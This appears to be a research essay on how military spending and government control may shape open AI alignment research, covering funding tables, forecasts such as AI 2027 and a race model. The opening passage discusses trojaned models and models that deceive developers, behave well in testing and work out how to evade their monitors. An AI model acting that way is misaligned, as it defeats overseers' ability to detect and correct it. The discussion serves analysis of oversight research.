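| International verification | Mixed: inspectors would also see one's own systems | Ways to check that other countries keep an agreement |

TrojAI is the best test of the argument because a model with a trojan, like a model that deceives its developers, behaves well during testing and badly later. A probe that detects trojans might also detect deception. But the TrojAI testers knew what they had planted and had clean models for comparison. If a model developed a harmful goal during ordinary training, researchers might have no example of the bad behavior and no clean version of the model. A capable model might also work out how its monitor operates and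 avoid it, which a planted trigger cannot do.

In the HACMS project, engineers could specify which parts of a computer's memory a camera program may use, so they could prove that it stayed within them. Nobody has a comparable specification for "does not mislead its user", so progress on military reliability could continue for years without solving the hardest part of alignment.

The two aims also differ over whose intentions count. A missile that always hits the target its operator selects is reliable, even if the operator selects a hospital. If alignment means only that a system follows its user's intentions, that missile is also aligned. Many alignment researchers also want a system to avoid serious harm to other people. The Pentagon's requirement for "any lawful use" shows that a military customer may regard such limits as a defect when a developer tries to build them in.

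Greater reliability can increase total risk if it leads to wider use. DARPA justified Assured Autonomy partly as a way to deploy autonomous systems "more rapidly and efficiently". If a new method halves accidents per mission but the military then flies four times as many missions, the number of accidents doubles. That may still be better than using systems with no safeguards, but a lower accident rate alone does not show that people are safer.

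Defense agencies sometimes fund work that limits weapons. From 1959, DARPA's predecessor paid for Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear tests. The project helped build a worldwide network of about 120 earthquake-monitoring stations, and scientists everywhere could use the data. The military had a reason to pay because American leaders wanted a way to check compliance with a test ban. Research on verifying AI agreements could attract defense money for the same reason if governments seriously pursued them.

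### The British and American institutes

The British and American governments founded AI safety institutes in late 2023 and gave both a new emphasis on security in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government told it to concentrate on serious threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave aside bias and freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also assesses foreign AI models.

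The British institute belongs to the science ministry and CAISI belongs to NIST, so neither is a military agency. The changes followed new political priorities as well as greater concern about national security, so the defense build-up explains them at most in part.

The British institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, or roughly $88 million. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024.

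The British institute and CAISI both continued to publish after the changes. The British institute maintains Inspect, free software for testing models, and in December 2025 it released a report on trends in the abilities of leading models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents based on one of them were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The evaluation served American commercial interests but also gave the public specific information about a safety problem.

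The British institute also kept funding alignment research. In July 2025, five months after its name change, it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from British and Canadian public bodies, philanthropies and companies, including Amazon and Anthropic. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the total had reached about £27 million, and the project had chosen its first 60 grants, in eight countries. The grants are open to academics in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. A government can therefore give an institute a security mission and still support open work on alignment. But the project depends partly on AI companies, which have their own interest in what researchers study.

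### Safety funding by source

Funders count safety research in different ways and for different years, so the figures below indicate only rough size.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense: DARPA | $36 million, fiscal 2019 | Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy; excludes GARD and IARPA's TrojAI |
| Civilian: British institute | about $88 million a year, 2025 | The whole institute, including model testing and staff |
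| Civilian: American institute | up to $10 million, fiscal 2024 | The whole institute |
| Civilian: National Science Foundation | $10.9 million, 2023 | First grants of a program on safe learning systems, partly with philanthropic money |
| Mixed: Alignment Project | about $36 million by February 2026 | Total pledges, to spend over several years |
| Philanthropic: Open Philanthropy | about $40 million, 2025 | Planned grants from one call for technical safety research |

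Adding up the rows would count some money twice. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large American foundation, contributed to the National Science Foundation's program, and the Alignment Project includes money from the British institute. The rows also mix yearly budgets with pledges for longer periods.

The table omits AI companies because they do not usually report spending on safety research separately. They may well spend more than any of the funders listed. A company with 100 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year in pay and computing, would spend $100 million a year, more than the whole British institute spends. But it is unclear which staff to count as safety researchers. For example, an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse questions about explosives makes it safer and also improves a commercial product.

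The defense figure depends just as much on how safety research is defined. DARPA's cybersecurity project, which is in the same budget line as its AI programs, had another $256 million in 2019. Including it would make the defense total about eight times as large and put defense well ahead of every other row. Counting only research on what goals AI systems learn would bring the 2019 figure close to zero.

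## Forecasts for open alignment research and company priorities

Forecasters have written little about how defense budgets will affect alignment research, and much more about whether the US government will take control of the leading AI companies. Government control could change who does safety research, and who may read it, faster than any budget vote could.

### A government project or gradual control

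In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 a government project would be under way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, the leading companies to merge their work more or less voluntarily, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought the companies might stay private, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's.

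Aschenbrenner assumed that models would keep improving rapidly, that officials would come to see them as decisive in war, and that only the government could protect the models from Chinese spies. His essay compares the change in officials' views to early 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending over 10 percent of GDP on it within weeks. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about AI's abilities and military importance but disputes that they lead to a government takeover.

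So far Aschenbrenner's premises have held up better than his conclusion. By 2026 Anthropic considered one of its models too dangerous for general release, and officials had intervened in the release of others. But the companies still compete, and Congress has not funded even the Pentagon's $46 billion plan for AI infrastructure, though the deadline is still one to two years away. The project would leave little room for open research if it happened as Aschenbrenner expected, with staff accepting constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave.

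*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional leading company, OpenBrain. It draws on trends in computing and benchmark scores, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. The story depends on AI soon doing most AI research, which would turn a lead of a few months into a military advantage.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026. In May 2027 it starts requiring security clearances for everyone who works on the company's models. Most employees get them quickly, but some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their roles or their jobs. So do some AI safety sympathizers, because they might become whistleblowers. By August the White House has a plan to use the Defense Production Act to give other companies' data centers to OpenBrain. The president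 does so in one of the scenario's two endings, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*.

The Pentagon's AI contracts grew in 2026, but they went to many companies instead of one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* credits the *AI 2027* scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026 and something like the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable model. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so its assessment is not independent. The closest real event to the scenario's firing of safety sympathizers is the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which was over contract terms, not individual employees' views. Most of the scenario's predictions about secrecy are for 2027 and may come true later, if at all. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though its median estimate was later. In July 2025, it changed its median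 date for superhuman coding AI to a year and a half later.

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, expected a more gradual process, in which the government would use more policy tools as its security worries grew and take full ownership only as a last resort. They listed thirteen sets of these tools, including reporting rules, limits on who may work at AI companies, control over what the companies publish, and government shareholdings. They thought full ownership unlikely because the industry had over $1 trillion in private funding and the main laboratories were closely tied to companies such as Google and Microsoft. One reader objected that a government truly afraid of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would find a way around such obstacles.

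Of the 2024 and 2025 forecasts, Cheng and Katzke's fits the events of 2026 best. The government influenced when companies released their models and put pressure on Anthropic, without owning any of the companies. But the forecast gave no probabilities and only illustrative dates, so it would have fit many other outcomes too. There is also no public sign yet that the government has used the tools that would most affect open research, such as classifying a company's own results or vetting its whole research staff.

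The law also favors gradual control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the Defense Production Act mainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. So a partnership that companies can profit from is more likely than a state-run project.

Government involvement would not necessarily make companies more careful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which players act as governments and AI companies. No team in the observed games delayed releasing its most powerful AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator almost always offered that option and many players knew the safety arguments. Players face no real consequences, so the games are only weak evidence of how executives would act.

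### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western AGI projects would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. It also argues that competition tempts companies to cut corners but gives them reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety work, which can make them look more responsible than their rivals. A single project would lack those reasons and face less pressure to sell access to its best models, which outside researchers need for their experiments.

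The main argument for merging Western AI projects is that it could lengthen the American lead over China and leave time to pause for safety. Forethought doubted this, because China might merge its own projects in response and try harder to steal American models. In late 2026 several Western projects remain, and the companies running them still publish safety research. But competition does not guarantee openness, since these companies have also become more secretive about their models.

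Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how much computing power a merged project could have, but did not predict that one will happen. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes three years of spending at about $244 billion a year, which matches the Apollo program's peak as a share of GDP. It also assumes that 80 percent of the money goes to hardware that improves by 30 percent a year. On these assumptions, the project could train a model with about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4 by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. The training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. The estimate assumes ample political support and leaves out the effect of so much demand on chip prices.

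The Pentagon's AI infrastructure request, spread over four years, is about 5 percent of the Apollo rate. The four largest technology companies' capital spending in 2025, about $400 billion, was well above it. A government that wanted a giant AI project could therefore gain more by pooling existing chips than by buying new ones. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. Pooling would need little new public money, but it could take away capacity that universities now rent.

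### Forecasts from 2026

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026, predicts that government control of AI companies will grow in stages. The government would first monitor companies through testing and reporting, then set conditions on training and release. Third, it would bring companies into classified development and get priority access to chips and power. Formal nationalization would follow only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

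Four events could speed this up: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The United States has largely reached the forecast's first stage. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June belongs to the second stage and the deals for classified networks to the third, so the stages overlap more than the forecast suggests. The Cairo Review also expects stronger government control to make open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive. That would give alignment researchers models to study, though perhaps not the most capable ones.

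Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* argues that nationalization has already begun, through equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government contracts. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Defining nationalization this broadly would include much ordinary industrial policy. The *AI 2027* team has published another scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", but Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

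### What rivals know about each other

Government control and military secrecy would also change how much AI developers know about their rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple mathematical model to show why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous.

In one model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

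Suppose company A has an ability of 0.8 and company B 0.5, both know these values, and *e* is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score is 0.4. B can beat that by cutting its safety to just under 0.1, and would, because a 10 percent chance of a safe victory is better than losing. A therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, where B cannot win even with no precautions. The probability of disaster is then 70 percent. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* were 0.5, A could choose 0.6 and still win.

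If neither company knows its own ability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of *μ* / (2*e*), again capped at 1. The table gives the winner's average safety level when *μ* is 1.

| What the two companies know | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No abilities | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Only their own ability | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Both abilities | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Safety is highest in both columns when companies know nothing, because those that don't know they are behind have less reason to gamble. In the second column, however, learning about a rival reduces the danger on average, since a company that knows it is far ahead can take full precautions. Extra competitors lower safety. With five companies that know nothing, the safety level at *e* = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

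A defense build-up could raise *e* by leading governments to treat a rival's success as a military defeat, and its contracts could keep more companies in the race. But the model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that one team wins everything, and that teams can't share safety methods. Publishing an easy way to detect deception would let every team be safer without slowing down, so the result supports caution about revealing capabilities but doesn't justify keeping alignment research secret.

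Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers openness about code, science, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals separately. Bostrom argued that most openness is useful in the short run because more people can benefit from the technology. In the long run, open code and science could keep rivals close behind the leader, who would then have less time to pause for safety. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good in both periods.

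Military secrecy could lead companies to advertise their models' benchmark scores while safety tests and contract limits stay classified. That would be nearly the opposite of sharing safety research and keeping capabilities research private. Some research is also hard to assign to either category. For example, a method for understanding what happens inside a model may help other companies build a more capable one.

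### Three conditional forecasts

The next table gives forecasts to 2030 under three assumptions about US spending. The pay figures use the earlier example of 10,000 researchers and its assumed elasticities. The numbers of military recruits are also assumed, so the results show relative size rather than precise predictions. Each column shows the effect of military demand alone.

| | Flat budgets | Steady growth | Wartime surge |
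|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Pentagon stays near $1 trillion a year | 5% growth a year after inflation; $46 billion for AI infrastructure over four years | War with a major power; $244 billion a year for an AI project |
| Military recruits | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Safety researchers' pay | 1% higher | 6% higher at first, then about 2% | about 22% higher |
| Academic compute | Little change | Up to 5% less | More than half lost |
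| Publication | Commercial secrecy remains the main limit | More closed projects, but most alignment papers stay open | Government review of work on the leading models |
| Company priorities | Commercial products, with some military versions | More work on reliability and security for government customers | Military orders first; less long-term alignment research |

**Flat budgets** are the scenario closest to what leading Democrats in Congress have suggested since the midterms. Technology companies would continue to set AI salaries, since the military would hire few people. Academic compute would depend mostly on civilian science budgets, which Congress largely protected in 2026. Companies would publish according to their commercial interests, which have driven most changes in their policies so far. They would have little financial reason to reorganize their research around military contracts.

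The weakest assumption here is that demand for AI will stay flat if total defense spending does. The Senate appropriators' bill would multiply funding for autonomous warfare while keeping the regular budget near the requested level. The Pentagon could also pay for more drones by cutting basic research, which would hurt universities even if total spending didn't grow.

**Steady growth.** Pay would rise at first because trained researchers are scarce, which fits Goolsbee's findings on defense spending and engineers' salaries. The increase would shrink as students finished their training. At first, a university group with a fixed grant could afford about 6 percent fewer people. The estimated loss of compute assumes that chip makers cannot increase production at all, so the true loss is probably smaller.

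The best precedent for how defense funding might affect publication is DARPA's shift to classified computer security research after 2001. Alignment research has more civilian and philanthropic funders than computer security had, so most of it will probably stay open. Companies would probably do more work on making AI systems resist attacks and behave predictably, and some of that work would help civilian users.

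The estimate depends most on whether the growth in defense spending pays for education. Cold War fellowships expanded the supply of physicists, but the 2027 request would cut the funds that support doctoral students. If AI talent stayed scarce, pay would remain about 6 percent higher, and universities would not recover the people they had lost.

If a wartime surge raised researchers' pay by 22 percent, a nonprofit with a fixed budget could employ about 18 percent fewer of them. Citizens with security clearances would probably get larger raises than average, while foreign researchers could lose access to the leading projects.

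For compute, $244 billion is about 40 percent of the $600 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026. If the government took that share of a fixed supply, prices would more than double at the elasticity assumed earlier, and a university with a fixed budget could buy almost 60 percent less. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could also reduce the supply.

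Officials might treat alignment papers as they treated patents in the Second World War, leaving most open and keeping secret the few that use the most capable models. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to make companies fill military orders first. Safety teams would probably concentrate on preventing theft and sabotage and on keeping models under their operators' control. They might leave questions such as how a model forms goals until after the war, even if the answers were needed sooner.

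The least certain step is whether war would lead to a large AI project. During the 2026 war with Iran, the White House asked for extra money for war costs and other defense activities, according to CSIS, but did not merge the AI companies. A longer war against a country with advanced AI might have a different result.

### Private money and contract terms

There is a good argument that rearmament will hardly matter for AI, and that changes in private investment matter far more than votes in Congress. The Pentagon's AI budget requests are small next to the spending of the largest technology companies, which would compete for researchers and guard their product secrets even without military customers. Most funders of open alignment research are civilian. A foundation can keep funding a university group while the defense budget rises, and the group can study open models without a security clearance.

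The argument is weaker if private investment falls. Chatham House lists concerns about an AI valuation bubble among the trends that could draw AI further into national security. If investors withdrew, government contracts would make up a larger share of AI companies' income, and some companies might come to depend on them.

The opposing argument is that the government can change research without spending much, because a contract clause costs almost nothing. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule applied to every supplier at once, and its order against Anthropic threatened far more revenue than the contract was worth. A clearance requirement could remove people from a safety team without raising anyone's pay, and an approval rule could delay the team's papers.

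The second argument is more convincing for publication and company priorities, and the first is more convincing for pay and compute. Court rulings could considerably weaken the second argument. If the final rulings confirm that the government may not punish a supplier for its public statements, a company could lose a military contract without risking its civilian business. If the rulings uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, companies will have more reason to avoid public disagreement even if defense budgets stay flat.

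### Signs to watch

Several public records could show which forecast is closest to events:

- **The final 2027 defense appropriations act.** Regular funding for the AI Arsenal would point to steady growth, especially if Congress repeated it in 2028. No funding in either year would point to flat budgets.
- **Money for universities.** If basic research and fellowships grew along with weapons programs, the cost to civilian research should shrink after several years.
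- **Orders for chips.** Government orders that displaced civilian customers under the Defense Production Act would be an early sign of a surge. Longer waits for university computing would show whether researchers were affected.
- **Job requirements.** A few safety jobs that require clearances would fit steady growth. A clearance rule for a company's entire research staff would fit a surge and the *AI 2027* scenario.
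- **Mergers and shared computing.** If leading companies combined their research teams or chips at the government's request, Aschenbrenner's forecast would look much stronger.
- **Safety publications.** A drop in papers only from teams with classified contracts would suggest that military work was the cause, while a general drop would point to commercial competition.
- **Review clauses.** Rules requiring government approval before publication in unclassified grants or contracts would show that secrecy was spreading, even if military spending stayed flat.
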